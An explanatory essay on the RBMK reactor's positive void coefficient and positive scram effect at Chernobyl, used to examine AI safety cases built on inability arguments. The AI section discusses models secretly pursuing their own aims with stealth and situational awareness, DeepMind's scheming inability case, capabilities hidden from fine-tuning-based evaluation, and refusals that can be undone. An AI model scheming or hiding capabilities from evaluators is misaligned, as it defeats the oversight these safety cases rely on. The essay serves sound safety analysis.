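# The RBMK positive void coefficient: safety properties that reverse with operating state, and what they imply for AI inability claims

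## What are a void coefficient and an inability argument?

The void coefficient of reactivity measures how steam in a reactor's cooling water affects the nuclear chain reaction. More steam slows the reaction if the coefficient is negative and speeds it up if the coefficient is positive. In the RBMK, a power reactor that Soviet institutes designed in the 1960s, the sign depended on the condition of the core. It was positive on 26 April 1986, when a low-power test ended in the destruction of Unit 4 at Chernobyl. In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, an inability argument is an argument that an AI system will not cause a certain harm because it lacks the capability to do so.

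### Neutrons, reactivity and β

A power reactor gets its heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, mainly those of uranium-235. Each uranium-235 fission releases 2.42 neutrons on average, and some of these split other nuclei. The released neutrons are fast, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material such as water or graphite that slows neutrons through repeated collisions. Many neutrons never cause a fission. Some escape from the core, and others are absorbed by uranium-238, the coolant, the structural metal, or the control rods, which operators move in and out to control how many neutrons are absorbed.

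*Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text from the United States Department of Energy (DOE), gives a numerical example of this balance. A generation starts with 1,000 neutrons, and fissions caused by fast neutrons add 40, making 1,040. Of these, 140 leak out before they have slowed down and uranium-238 captures 180 as they slow, which leaves 720 slow neutrons. Another 100 leak out, materials other than fuel absorb 125, and the fuel absorbs the remaining 495. The resulting fissions release 1,000 new neutrons, which start the next generation. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the one before. Here k is exactly 1, so the reactor is critical and its power stays level.

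Reactivity, written ρ, measures the distance from that balance and is defined as ρ = (k − 1)/k. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Small changes in absorption matter a great deal. If the non-fuel materials in the example absorb 115 neutrons instead of 125, and nothing else changes, the fuel absorbs 505, the next generation numbers about 1,020, and ρ is close to +0.02. In a power reactor, that would be a catastrophe because of how fast the power would rise.

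Nearly all fission neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at once. A small fraction, β, are delayed neutrons, which come seconds later from the decay of fission products. *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for the Canadian CANDU reactor, gives β as 0.007 for fresh fuel and somewhat lower for fuel that has been in use. A prompt neutron lasts about 0.001 seconds from birth to absorption. Delayed neutrons appear about 12.5 seconds late on average, which raises the average time between generations to roughly 0.1 seconds. At a reactivity of +0.0005, power would grow by a factor of 2.7 about every 2 seconds without delayed neutrons, but about every 200 seconds with them, which is slow enough for operators and motor-driven rods to manage.

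They can do so only while the chain reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. The prompt neutrons alone multiply by k(1 − β) from one generation to the next, and this product reaches 1 when ρ = β. Above +1β, the prompt neutrons sustain a growing chain reaction by themselves, and power can multiply many times over before a rod has moved any useful distance. Reactivity is therefore often stated in units of β. The +0.02 in the example above is nearly +3β.

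### The void coefficient and the power coefficient

When water boils in a reactor core, it forms steam bubbles, which engineers call voids. The void fraction is the share of the coolant's volume they occupy. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the revised account by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines the void coefficient as the change in reactivity divided by the change in void fraction that produced it. The unit is usually reactivity per percent of steam. Soviet documents also give the effect of losing all the water at once, in units of β.

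Liquid water both slows neutrons and absorbs them, so replacing it with steam has two opposite effects on the reaction. In most Western power reactors, water is both the coolant and the moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Boiling therefore leaves fewer slow neutrons, and the reaction weakens. In a reactor with a separate solid moderator, boiling mainly removes an absorber, which leaves more neutrons to cause fissions. This second design tends to have a positive void coefficient, though the sign also depends on what else in the core absorbs neutrons.

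The power coefficient is the broader quantity: the change in reactivity per unit change in power, with all feedbacks added together. A rise in power makes more steam. It also heats the fuel, and hotter uranium-238 captures more neutrons, which lowers reactivity. Leaving other effects aside, one can write

power coefficient = (void coefficient × extra steam per megawatt) + (fuel temperature coefficient × extra fuel temperature per megawatt).

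The "fast" power coefficient counts only effects that follow a change in power almost at once, not slow ones such as the warming of a large mass of graphite. Because the power coefficient is a sum, a reactor can have a positive void coefficient and still have a negative power coefficient, if the fuel's negative contribution outweighs the steam's positive one. But every factor in the sum may vary with the reactor's condition, so the balance may vary too.

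The sign of the total determines whether a disturbance dies away. In an example with figures invented for easy arithmetic, a reactor is in balance at 1,000 megawatts (MW) when an operator withdraws a rod slightly, adding 0.10β of reactivity. If the power coefficient is −0.001β per megawatt, the surplus shrinks as power rises. It is gone after a rise of 100 MW, and the reactor settles at 1,100 MW without further action by the operator. If the coefficient is instead +0.001β per megawatt, the same 100 MW rise adds another 0.10β, so the surplus is 0.20β and power climbs faster than before. The surplus reaches 0.30β at 200 MW above the starting point and 1β at 900 MW above it. This reactor would not settle at any level by itself. Control rods may still stop the rise, and a good control system can manage a weakly positive coefficient, but the time available shrinks as the power grows.

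### The RBMK-1000

RBMK is the Russian abbreviation for "high-power channel-type reactor", and the "1000" in RBMK-1000 is the electrical output in megawatts. The core produces 3,200 MW of heat. According to *RBMK Reactors*, an overview from the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's international body, no other power reactor combines a graphite moderator with water cooling. Russia still operates several RBMKs.

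The core is a stack of graphite blocks, 7 m high and 11.8 m across, with vertical channels running through it. In the fourth unit at Chernobyl, 1,660 of these channels held fuel. Each fuel channel is a zirconium-alloy tube 80 mm wide, in which water flows upwards past bundles of 18 thin rods of slightly enriched uranium. Pumps drive the water in at about 270 °C and about 70 times atmospheric pressure. It boils on the way up and leaves the top as a mixture of water and steam. Large drums separate the two, sending the steam to the turbines and the remaining water back to the pumps. Because each channel is a separate pressure vessel, a machine can isolate one and replace its spent fuel while the reactor runs. A core that started with entirely new fuel therefore becomes a mixture of new and old over its first few years.

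The later units, including Chernobyl's fourth, had 211 control rods. Most entered from above, and 24 shortened rods entered from below to even out the power across the core. Keeping the power even was difficult because the core was so large that the chain reaction in one region was only weakly connected to the reaction in a distant one. The IAEA's advisers compared controlling it to running several independent reactors in one volume. A description of an RBMK's condition therefore has to include where in the core the power, the rods and the older fuel are, as well as the total power.

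### What "inherent" leaves open

Engineers call a safety property inherent when it follows from the materials and geometry of the machine, so it works without anything detecting a fault or anyone acting. A negative power coefficient is the standard example. A shutdown system is not inherent, because it needs a signal, a mechanism and time. American licensing rules use the word in the same sense. Criterion 11 of *10 CFR 50 App A* requires designers to ensure that the reactor's prompt inherent feedback "tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity".

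However, the criterion applies only "in the power operating range". This restriction is easy to overlook because in ordinary speech an inherent property is one that a thing cannot lose. In a reactor, "inherent" describes the source of the protection, not the conditions under which it exists. The feedback changes as fuel burns, rods move and water boils, even though the design stays the same.

An operating state is the set of running conditions that may affect a system's safety properties. For an RBMK, these conditions include power level, fuel age, rod positions, and the flow and temperature of the water. The verified range of a property is the set of operating states in which someone has measured or soundly calculated it. The permitted range is the set of operating states that the rules and equipment allow.

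If the verified range covers the whole permitted range, evidence supports a claim about the property in every permitted state. If part of the permitted range lies outside the verified range, the claim rests on extrapolation there. The property may hold in those states, but nobody has established that it does. The RBMK's permitted range was wider than the IAEA's advisers were first told. In 1986 Soviet experts told them that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 MW of thermal power. Neither the design, the regulations nor the operating instructions contained such a ban, and the advisers later concluded that there should have been one. A written rule can exclude a state from the permitted range, but unless a device enforces the rule, operators can still reach that state by mistake or under pressure.

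### Inability arguments in AI safety cases

AI developers now argue for safety using safety cases, which have roots in nuclear engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adopts from earlier safety engineering. The paper dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The definition limits the safety claim to a particular environment, much as Criterion 11 limits its requirement on inherent feedback to a range of power.

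Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments open to an AI developer into four kinds, and explained them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. Perhaps the robber is an infant (inability), or is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or perhaps the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond (deference). Inability is the most sweeping of these claims, since an infant needs no guard. It asserts that the AI system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model and lifted every restriction on it. As Clymer and colleagues lay it out, the argument needs six premises:

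1. A red team, meaning people whose job is to attack the system, has identified the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the harm.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, safe substitutes for the real thing, such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training on examples of how to do them.
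4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing while it learns, or while others modify it, during the period of use.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system will be.

A proxy task for biological weapons might be to answer more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly. Premises 1 to 3 describe work that someone has done. The remaining three are most open to challenge because they extend the result to training methods, modifications and strategies that nobody has tried. Clymer and colleagues concede, for example, that researchers do not yet have a good understanding of when fine-tuning fails to reveal an ability. They propose adding a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails much easier versions of the task, so that a moderate improvement would still leave it harmless.

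The same authors expected inability to serve mainly for weaker systems, because an AI able to do half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly forecast that early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones would have to rely on something else. The argument is still used, however. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still finds agreement in the literature on a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a case that Google DeepMind made in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to do severe harm, and that tests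 on proxy tasks showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has the strongest wording. Its sample claim is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The paper groups this under "intrinsic" arguments with the claim that training makes the model refuse forbidden requests. The two claims are quite different, because a model that refuses may still have the full capability, and anyone who undoes the refusal obtains it.

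DeepMind's case concerns an unplanned inability. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on stealth tests, presumably because it was not yet good enough at stealth. A designed inability is one that developers produce on purpose, for example by filtering texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data, or by unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. (Clymer and colleagues list unlearning among their examples of control arguments, so the border between inability and control is not sharp.) With a designed inability, the developer can point to a cause as well as to test results. But a model with one subject removed may still be highly capable in everything around the gap, whereas a generally weak model tends to fail easier tasks too, which gives it a margin of safety. A record of what the developer removed also does not by itself establish what the model could do if someone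 supplied new documents, tools or training.

The RBMK's feedback likewise came from how the reactor was built. Engineers had checked it in only part of the range where the rules let the reactor run, and even within that part its sign changed as the fuel burned and the absorbers came out. A developer who relies on a designed inability has tested it in certain operating states, with particular prompts, tools and amounts of fine-tuning, but needs it to hold in every state users may put the model in.

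## Why did steam raise reactivity more as the fuel burned and the absorbers came out?

A new RBMK core had a void coefficient slightly below zero. The coefficient rose to about +5β over a few years of normal running, as the fuel burned and the operators removed most of the fixed absorbers that had held down the reactivity of the fresh fuel. In *Chernobyl*, a technical review for Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, Howieson and Snell (1987) ranked "variation of void reactivity with operating state" third among the design features that made the accident worse, after the shutdown system and the containment.

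### Less absorption against less moderation

When water boils, the core loses both a neutron absorber and a moderator. In *Chernobyl*, a brochure for lay readers, Snell and Howieson (1991) compare the absorption of neutrons by liquid water to that by xenon, a fission product.

The loss of moderation lowers reactivity because uranium-238 captures more neutrons. The hydrogen in water slows neutrons in very few collisions. Without it, a neutron spends longer at the intermediate energies where uranium-238 is most likely to capture it, so fewer neutrons slow down and go on to split uranium-235.

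The DOE's example neutron balance can show how the two combine. In it, 620 slow neutrons remain in the core. The fuel absorbs 495 and everything else absorbs 125. Suppose water absorbs 10 of the 125. If all the water boils away, the remaining materials share those 10 neutrons in proportion to how strongly they absorb, so about 8 go to the fuel and 2 to the rest. The next generation then has about 1,016 neutrons, up from 1,000, and reactivity is +0.016.

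If, with less moderation, uranium-238 captures 5 more neutrons before they slow down, the next generation falls to about 1,008, which is still a gain. If it captures 20 more instead, the next generation is only 984 and reactivity is −0.017. The water absorbed the same number of neutrons in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from its share of the slowing.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let F, W and A stand for how strongly the fuel, the water and all other materials absorb slow neutrons. The fuel's share of the slow neutrons is F/(F + W + A) with water in the core and F/(F + A) without it. Losing the water therefore increases the fuel's share by the fraction

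gain from lost absorption = W/(F + A).

If boiling also reduces the number of slow neutrons by a fraction m, reactivity rises, to a good approximation, when W/(F + A) is greater than m. This rule ignores neutrons that leak out of the core and assumes that all slow neutrons have the same energy, which is a poor approximation once the fuel contains plutonium. It still shows that the void effect is the difference between two small quantities, so a modest change in either can reverse its sign.

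### Graphite, channel spacing and enrichment

In an RBMK, graphite keeps m small. Each fuel channel runs through a graphite block 25 cm square. *Evaluation of coolant density history effect in RBMK type fuel modelling* (Tonkunas, Pabarcius and Slavickas, 2020) gives this dimension for the RBMK-1500, a more powerful version of the reactor with the same channel spacing. Seen from above, one block covers 625 square centimetres. The channel's bore takes up about 50 of these, and the 18 fuel rods fill roughly half the bore, leaving about 24 square centimetres for water. Graphite therefore covers more than 20 times as much area as water.

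A neutron needs over a hundred collisions with carbon to become slow, compared with fewer than twenty with hydrogen. But carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and there is enough graphite between channels to provide the collisions. Most neutrons leave one channel fast and are already slow when they reach the next. Boiling therefore reduces moderation only slightly, and the steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water did.

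A reactor is under-moderated if adding moderator would raise its reactivity, and over-moderated if adding moderator would lower it. Ordinary water-cooled reactors are under-moderated by design. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident* used a computer model of the RBMK with different proportions of fuel channels, control channels and water-filled channels, and found that water density had the most critical effect on reactivity. It concluded that an under-moderated water reactor could not go through the Chernobyl accident sequence, which is specific to over-moderated reactors whose main moderator is solid.

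How positive an RBMK's void coefficient is depends first on the lattice pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring channels. A smaller pitch leaves less graphite between channels, so more neutrons reach a channel before they have fully slowed. The water inside then contributes more to slowing them, and losing that contribution reduces reactivity more. In the rule above, a smaller pitch makes m larger and the void coefficient less positive.

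Enrichment, the percentage of uranium-235 in the fuel, affects the coefficient through F. Richer fuel absorbs a larger share of the slow neutrons, so the water absorbs a smaller share and F rises less when the water boils away. The IAEA lists pitch, enrichment, burnup, the number of additional absorbers and the number of inserted control rods among the conditions on which the coefficient significantly depends. Of these five, only pitch is fixed once the graphite is in place. Enrichment changes when the plant loads different fuel, and the other three change during ordinary operation.

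### What burning does to the fuel

Fission uses up uranium-235, while some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, part of which also splits easily. Tonkunas and colleagues calculated both changes for a later RBMK fuel that starts with 2.6% uranium-235 and a little erbium, a neutron absorber. They found that the fuel loses about a third of its uranium-235 in the first 9,000 megawatt-days per tonne and nearly four fifths by 27,000. At that point it contains about half as much plutonium-239 as uranium-235 and, counting the plutonium, about a third as many easily split nuclei as it started with.

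The loss of uranium-235 lowers F and so raises W/(F + A). This effect can be overstated, because plutonium-239 absorbs slow neutrons more strongly than uranium-235, so it replaces much of the lost absorption, and the accumulating fission products add to A. If all slow neutrons had the same energy, burnup might not change the void effect much.

Plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons especially well at energies near 0.3 electronvolts, somewhat above the energy of most slow neutrons. RBMK graphite runs at about 700 °C, according to Snell and Howieson, and the water is below 300 °C, so neutrons coming from the graphite lose a little more energy in the water before they enter the fuel. When the water is gone, they reach the fuel with slightly more energy, more of them are close to 0.3 electronvolts, and the plutonium undergoes more fission. The more plutonium the fuel contains, the more reactivity this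 adds.

In 1980 the institute that designed the RBMK listed the factors that affected its safety. A Soviet commission on the accident quotes the list in a report that the IAEA reprinted. According to the list, burnup made the coefficient of reactivity positive and then kept raising it, and also increased the positive effect of heating the graphite. Both findings fit the plutonium explanation well. Hotter graphite sends more energetic neutrons into the fuel, just as missing water does, so plutonium would be expected to strengthen both effects.

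Burnup also lowers β, the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, because plutonium-239 takes over some of the fission and releases a smaller fraction of delayed neutrons than uranium-235. Calculations for the RBMK-1000 after the accident gave a void coefficient of −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per percent of steam with fresh fuel and +2.0 to +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ at steady refuelling, when the plant continually replaces its oldest fuel and the average burnup stays level. They put the effect of losing all the coolant at −2β for fresh fuel and +4 to +5β for steady refuelling. If each coefficient is constant from all water to all steam, these figures imply a β of about 0.0065 in the fresh core and 0.005 in the older one. A reactivity gain of 0.020 would then be about 3β in the fresh core but 4β in the older one, where it takes the reactor further past the point at which prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction.

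The void coefficient also depends on the density of the water around the fuel as it burned. In an RBMK-1500 at full power, water density falls from about 0.78 grams per cubic centimetre near the bottom of a channel to about 0.25 near the top. Less dense water slows neutrons less, which changes how fast the fuel uses up uranium-235 and builds up plutonium. Tonkunas and colleagues compared fuel burned at 0.25 and at 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre and found that the amounts of individual nuclides differed by up to 6% at high burnup. Accounting for this density history raised the calculated void coefficient by at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per percent of steam. They call the increase slight, although its upper limit is about a fifth of the steady-refuelling coefficient given above.

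A core's void effect therefore can't be determined from a single burnup figure. The fuel in Chernobyl's Unit 4 had an average burnup of 10,300 megawatt-days per tonne in April 1986, but three quarters of the assemblies were from the first load and had reached 10,000 to 15,000. *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident* allowed for this by calculating the effect of extra steam twice, once at the average burnup that the Soviet authorities had reported and once at the maximum.

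### What removing the absorbers does

If every channel of a new RBMK held fresh fuel, the core would have far more reactivity than the control rods could comfortably hold down. The first load therefore included about 240 additional absorbers containing boron, in channels that would otherwise have held fuel. As the fuel burned and its reactivity fell, the operators replaced the absorbers with fuel, and by April 1986 Unit 4 had one absorber left.

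These absorbers count toward A in the rule. When water near an absorber boils away, the absorber captures some of the neutrons the water would have absorbed. Once the absorber is gone, more of those neutrons go to the fuel.

Soviet engineers measured the void coefficient as their reactors went through this change, starting with Leningrad Unit 1 in 1973. The Soviet commission gives results for three units with fuel enriched to 1.8%, all measured above half of nominal power. The last row of the table gives the calculated effect of losing all the coolant.

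| Core | Early state | Void effect | Later state | Void effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1, measured | 211 absorbers | −0.22β | 32 absorbers | +5.1β |
| Chernobyl 1, measured | 215 absorbers | −0.16β | 39 absorbers | +4.9β |
| Chernobyl 2, measured | 179 absorbers | −0.38β | 40 absorbers | +5.3β |
| RBMK-1000, calculated loss of all coolant | fresh fuel | −2β | steady refuelling | +4 to +5β |

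The measurements and the calculation agree well for the older cores, but for the new ones the calculated effect is several times larger than the measured one. The two are not quite the same quantity, because a measurement on a running reactor can follow only small changes around the normal amount of steam, whereas the calculation removes all of the water. The early measurements may also come from cores that had already lost some of their absorbers.

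The coefficient may have been negative for only a small part of this process. At Leningrad 1 it rose by 5.32β while the operators removed 179 absorbers, an average of about 0.030β per absorber. If it rose linearly between the two measurements, it would have reached zero after about 7 removals (0.22/0.030), with some 204 absorbers still in the core. The same method gives about 6 removals for Chernobyl 1 and 9 for Chernobyl 2.

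This is only an illustration, because the straight line treats the whole change as an effect of removing absorbers, when burnup caused part of it. The two happened together because operators removed absorbers to make up for the reactivity that the fuel lost as it burned. The number of absorbers alone also does not determine the coefficient. Chernobyl 2 had a coefficient of −0.38β with 179 absorbers, whereas the Leningrad line gives about +0.7β for that number.

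The absorbers also had their own effect on the void coefficient. After the accident, Soviet engineers put 80 fixed absorbers into each of the remaining RBMKs to lower it (Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues, 1993). They would have had no reason to do this if burnup alone had raised the coefficient.

### What withdrawing the control rods does

Control rods are also absorbers, so withdrawing them lowers A. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) is the amount of reactivity the inserted rods suppress, expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. According to the 1980 list, a lower ORM shifts every reactivity coefficient except that of fuel temperature in the positive direction. Burnup and the number of additional absorbers change over months, but the ORM can change within hours.

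Unlike removing a fixed absorber, withdrawing an RBMK control rod usually added moderator to the core as well as taking out an absorber. The designers had attached a length of graphite, called a follower or displacer, below the absorbing section of most rods. As the rod rose, the graphite filled the space below the absorbing section and kept out water, which would have absorbed neutrons and cancelled part of the rod's effect.

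Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Physical Basis for the Void Reactivity Effect*, calculated the void effect for several arrangements of the RBMK lattice, some with absorber rods in the control channels and others with followers made of various materials. For each arrangement they compared the part of the effect that came from changed absorption with the part from changed moderation, and so identified why the coefficient depends on the number of rods. When they replaced the graphite in the followers with a material that does not moderate neutrons, the coefficient depended less on how many rods were in the core.

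That result means the graphite must contribute to the mechanism. The alternative followers replace the absorber just as graphite does, so if withdrawn rods mattered only because they had stopped absorbing, one weakly absorbing follower would be about as good as another. Graphite slows neutrons on their way to the neighbouring fuel channels, which leaves less slowing for the water there to do, so boiling removes less moderation. In the terms of the rule, withdrawing a rod lowers both A and m, and both changes make the void coefficient more positive. Chan and Dastur suggested non-moderating followers as an economical way to help reduce the coefficient. The change would have weakened the dependence on rods but not eliminated it, because withdrawing a rod would still remove its absorber.

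### High burnup and the move to 2% fuel

According to the Soviet commission, the designers foresaw that the ratio of uranium to graphite they had chosen would make the coefficient strongly positive by the time the reactor reached steady refuelling. They accepted this because they wanted high burnup. Fuel that stays in the reactor longer produces more electricity per tonne of uranium, so the plant buys and replaces fewer assemblies. The design figure for Unit 4 was 20,000 megawatt-days per tonne. The designers also expected the reactor to stay stable at void coefficients well above zero.

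The IAEA's advisers instead say that the design documentation gave a negative coefficient for both the initial and the steady state. The commission's account seems more likely, at least for the later units. A second Soviet group's report in the same volume lists a coefficient of +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per percent of steam among the main design characteristics of Unit 4.

Nearly every way of keeping the coefficient down would have reduced burnup. With less graphite, uranium-238 would have captured more neutrons. Absorbers left in the core, or rods kept further in, would have absorbed neutrons that could have kept old fuel going for longer. Replacing the fuel early would have reduced burnup directly. The fuel was only 1.8% enriched, so there was little spare reactivity to offset these losses.

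The positive coefficient did cause trouble in normal operation. In such a large core, power can rise on one side while it falls on the other. These tilts developed faster as the void coefficient increased. At about +5β they took only 3 minutes to develop, which made the reactor unstable and hard to control. In 1976 the Soviet authorities decided to convert the RBMKs to 2% enriched fuel and to install automatic controls that responded to local changes in power. A draft design from 1965 had already specified 2% fuel, but the technical design reduced the enrichment to 1.8%. Units 3 and 4 at Chernobyl used 2% fuel from the beginning.

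Richer fuel raises F, so the change helped, but only to a limited extent. Raising the enrichment from 1.8% to 2% adds 2 kg of uranium-235 to each tonne of fuel. In the results of Tonkunas and colleagues, RBMK fuel loses about 1 kg of uranium-235 per tonne for every 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne early in its life. At that rate, the extra 2 kg would be gone after about 2,000 megawatt-days per tonne, a fifth of the average burnup Unit 4 had reached by the time of the accident.

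The Soviet commission reports that, in practice, the void coefficient again approached +5β with 2% fuel, a burnup of 1,100 to 1,200 megawatt-days per assembly and an ORM of 26 to 30 rods. An assembly held 114.7 kg of uranium, so this burnup is about 10,000 megawatt-days per tonne, very close to Unit 4's average.

The gain disappeared partly because the reactor had to stay critical. At steady power the reactivity must be zero, so any surplus from richer fuel has to be offset. A plant can do this by leaving absorbers in the core or by keeping the fuel in for longer. Unit 4 had kept its fuel in for longer, with one additional absorber left and most of its first load still in place. Later RBMK fuel combined higher enrichment with erbium, an absorber in the fuel itself that offset part of the surplus.

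## How could inserting the shutdown rods raise the power?

When an RBMK control rod was fully withdrawn, the bottom of its channel held water. A shutdown signal drove the rod down, and a length of graphite at its lower end pushed this water out of the core long before any absorber reached the bottom. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose near the bottom of the core while it fell near the top. The reactivity that fully withdrawn rods added as they began to enter is called the positive scram effect, after the term for an emergency shutdown. Its size depended on how many rods were fully withdrawn and how power was distributed in the core. In some states, it exceeded the reactivity that the absorbers removed in the first few seconds.

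### One second of movement

The absorbing part of a standard rod was 5 m long. A graphite displacer, 4.5 m long according to the World Nuclear Association, hung below it on a telescopic link that left a 1.25 m gap for water. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the absorber's tip was level with the top of the 7 m core and the displacer sat in the middle, with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below. Of the 187 rods that entered from above, all but 12 had displacers.

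After a scram signal, the rods moved at about 0.4 m per second. The table shows how a channel changed after one second of movement, starting with its rod fully withdrawn. The material in the rest of the channel stayed the same.

| Depth below the top of the core | Before | After | Effect on reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 m | water | absorber | lowers it |
| 1.25 to 1.65 m | graphite | water | lowers it |
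| 5.75 to 6.15 m | water | graphite | raises it |

The absorber captures many more neutrons than water does, so the change at the top is the largest. If the neutrons were spread evenly over the height of the core, the rod would lower reactivity from the start. But a change in absorption matters more where there are more neutrons, roughly in proportion to the square of their local density. Suppose, using invented figures, that the three changes are worth −5, −1 and +1 when the neutrons are spread evenly, a total of −5. If the neutrons are three times as dense in the lowest of the three layers as in the other two, the change there counts nine times as much. The total is then −5 − 1 + 9 = +3, and the rod raises reactivity.

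At 0.4 m per second, the displacer took about three seconds to push out all the water below it. After that it could add no more reactivity at the bottom of the core, while the absorber kept moving down. But a full insertion took 18 seconds, and for most of that time these rods had no absorber in the lower part of the core.

According to the Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprinted, the 1965 draft specified absorbers and displacers 7 m long, enough to cover the whole core. Displacers of that length would have left no water beneath them. The designers later shortened most of the absorbers to 6 m and then to 5 m. The draft also set aside 68 rods for emergency protection, compared with 24 in the later reactors.

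### Why a scram took 18 seconds

The rods moved slowly mainly because they fitted closely in their channels and had to push through the cooling water. The design documents contained no analysis of how fast the rods needed to move. The designers expected RBMKs to supply a large share of the electricity on their grids, and for most faults they wanted a controlled reduction in power rather than an abrupt stop. They planned to drop all the rods only if the plant lost its power supply completely.

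In 1986 Soviet experts told the IAEA that the large number of rods made up for their slow motion. That is reasonable if every rod removes reactivity as soon as it moves, but if the rods first add reactivity, having more of them makes the first seconds worse.

The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the RBMK, argued in 1976 for an additional, faster shutdown system because it was concerned about the reactivity that steam would add if a pipe broke. Nobody installed such a system before the accident.

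### How the effect depended on the state of the core

When a rod with a displacer was fully withdrawn, 1.25 m of water remained at the bottom of its channel, and the graphite displacer pushed this water out as the rod was inserted. A rod already 1.4 m into the core had no such water left to push out, and its absorber tip was in a region with more neutrons, so inserting it further reduced reactivity at once. The change in reactivity during the first seconds of a scram therefore depended on how many rods were in each position.

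The effects of inserting the rods also depended on how power was distributed vertically in the core. Fission produces iodine that decays into xenon-135, a very strong neutron absorber. After a reduction in power, xenon builds up for several hours and tends to be most concentrated where the power was highest, in the middle of the core. The power can then peak near both the top and the bottom, with a trough between them, and the upper and lower halves of the core affect each other only weakly.

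With such a double peak, inserting the rods lowered reactivity in the upper half and raised it in the lower half, which the Soviet commission calls the "rocker" effect. The power then shifted downwards, giving the displacers at the bottom more influence and the absorbers at the top less. The invented example above leaves out this shift because it keeps the distribution of neutrons fixed while the rod moves. According to the IAEA's advisers, the shift could happen whatever the distribution had been just before the rods moved, even if the upper half had more power. The commission also cites calculations that a layer of an RBMK core between 0.7 and 2.0 m thick, depending on its condition, could sustain a chain reaction by itself. The water columns were 1.25 m high, which is within that range.

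Below 10% of full power, operators had no good way to tell whether the power was mostly in the top or the bottom of the core, because the control system relied on detectors outside the core, all of them at mid-height.

After the accident, the institute that designed the reactor calculated the effect of a scram at three values of the ORM, the count of equivalent inserted rods. With an ORM of about 30, which corresponds to roughly 100 rods each lowered by 1.4 m, the rods introduced strong negative reactivity. At about 15, they introduced less than 1β of negative reactivity in the first six seconds. At 7, the reactivity they had introduced was positive for the first eight seconds. In that time the absorber tips would have travelled about 3.2 m, nearly half the height of the core.

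The middle result is also worrying, even though the rods reduced reactivity. The operating rules required an immediate shutdown when the ORM fell to 15, a state in which a scram worked slowly. In those six seconds the rods could remove far less reactivity than the 4 to 5β that a loss of all the coolant could add.

These figures come from models, and estimates of the effect's importance differ. Landeyro and Buccafurni (1991) used Monte Carlo calculations, which follow large numbers of simulated neutrons, and varied the vertical distribution of burnup, the model of the displacer, the conditions in the control channels and the positions of the rods. They concluded that the rods played only a minor role in the reactivity balance of the Chernobyl accident and that steam contributed most. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive. Engineers had already measured the effect, so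 its existence does not depend on these models.

### What the ORM counted

The ORM had two purposes that pulled in the same direction but called for different things. One was to control the shape of the power. An operator who wants to correct a tilt needs rods that are partly inserted, so that they can move either way. The other was to preserve the ability to shut down, which required enough rods with their absorbers already in a region where a small movement would remove a lot of reactivity. (A low ORM also made the void coefficient more positive.)

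The operating procedures dealt only with the first purpose. They called for at least 26 to 30 rods in steady operation at full power, and for the chief engineer's permission to go below 26. The design documents for the plant's third stage let the chief engineer approve up to three days below 26 rods and prohibited operation only below 10. Neither treated the ORM as a measure of whether the emergency system would work, so the staff regarded it as an aid to keeping the power even.

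The operators could not easily monitor the ORM either. The computer that calculated it was about 50 m from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements. Otherwise, the operators had to read the rod positions from the instruments, correct each reading for a non-linear scale and add them up by hand. When the ORM fell too low, no alarm sounded and no automatic system shut the reactor down.

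The staff apparently believed that any arrangement of rods was safe as long as the total was at least 15. The IAEA's advisers called this "far from true", because a count of equivalent rods leaves out where the rods are. A faster computer would not have fixed this more basic problem.

Two rod arrangements with the same ORM can respond differently to a scram. As a rough illustration, suppose a rod's worth were proportional to the length of absorber in the core, so that an ORM of 15 meant 75 m of absorber. An operator could reach this with 15 rods fully inserted and the other 172 fully withdrawn. In a scram, the 15 could not reduce reactivity further because they were already in, and nearly all of the 172 would begin by pushing water out of the bottom of the core. The operator could also reach 75 m with about 54 rods lowered by 1.4 m and 133 fully withdrawn. In that case, the 54 rods would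 start reducing reactivity immediately.

In reality, a rod's worth also depends on the neutrons around it, so even the total was uncertain. The designers' 1980 study found that at low power a rod near a peak could be worth tens of times as much as one far from it. On 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed Unit 4 during a scram. Later calculations of the ORM about a minute before that scram used the same rod positions but gave 1.9 with the standard vertical power curve and 6 to 8 with the measured one.

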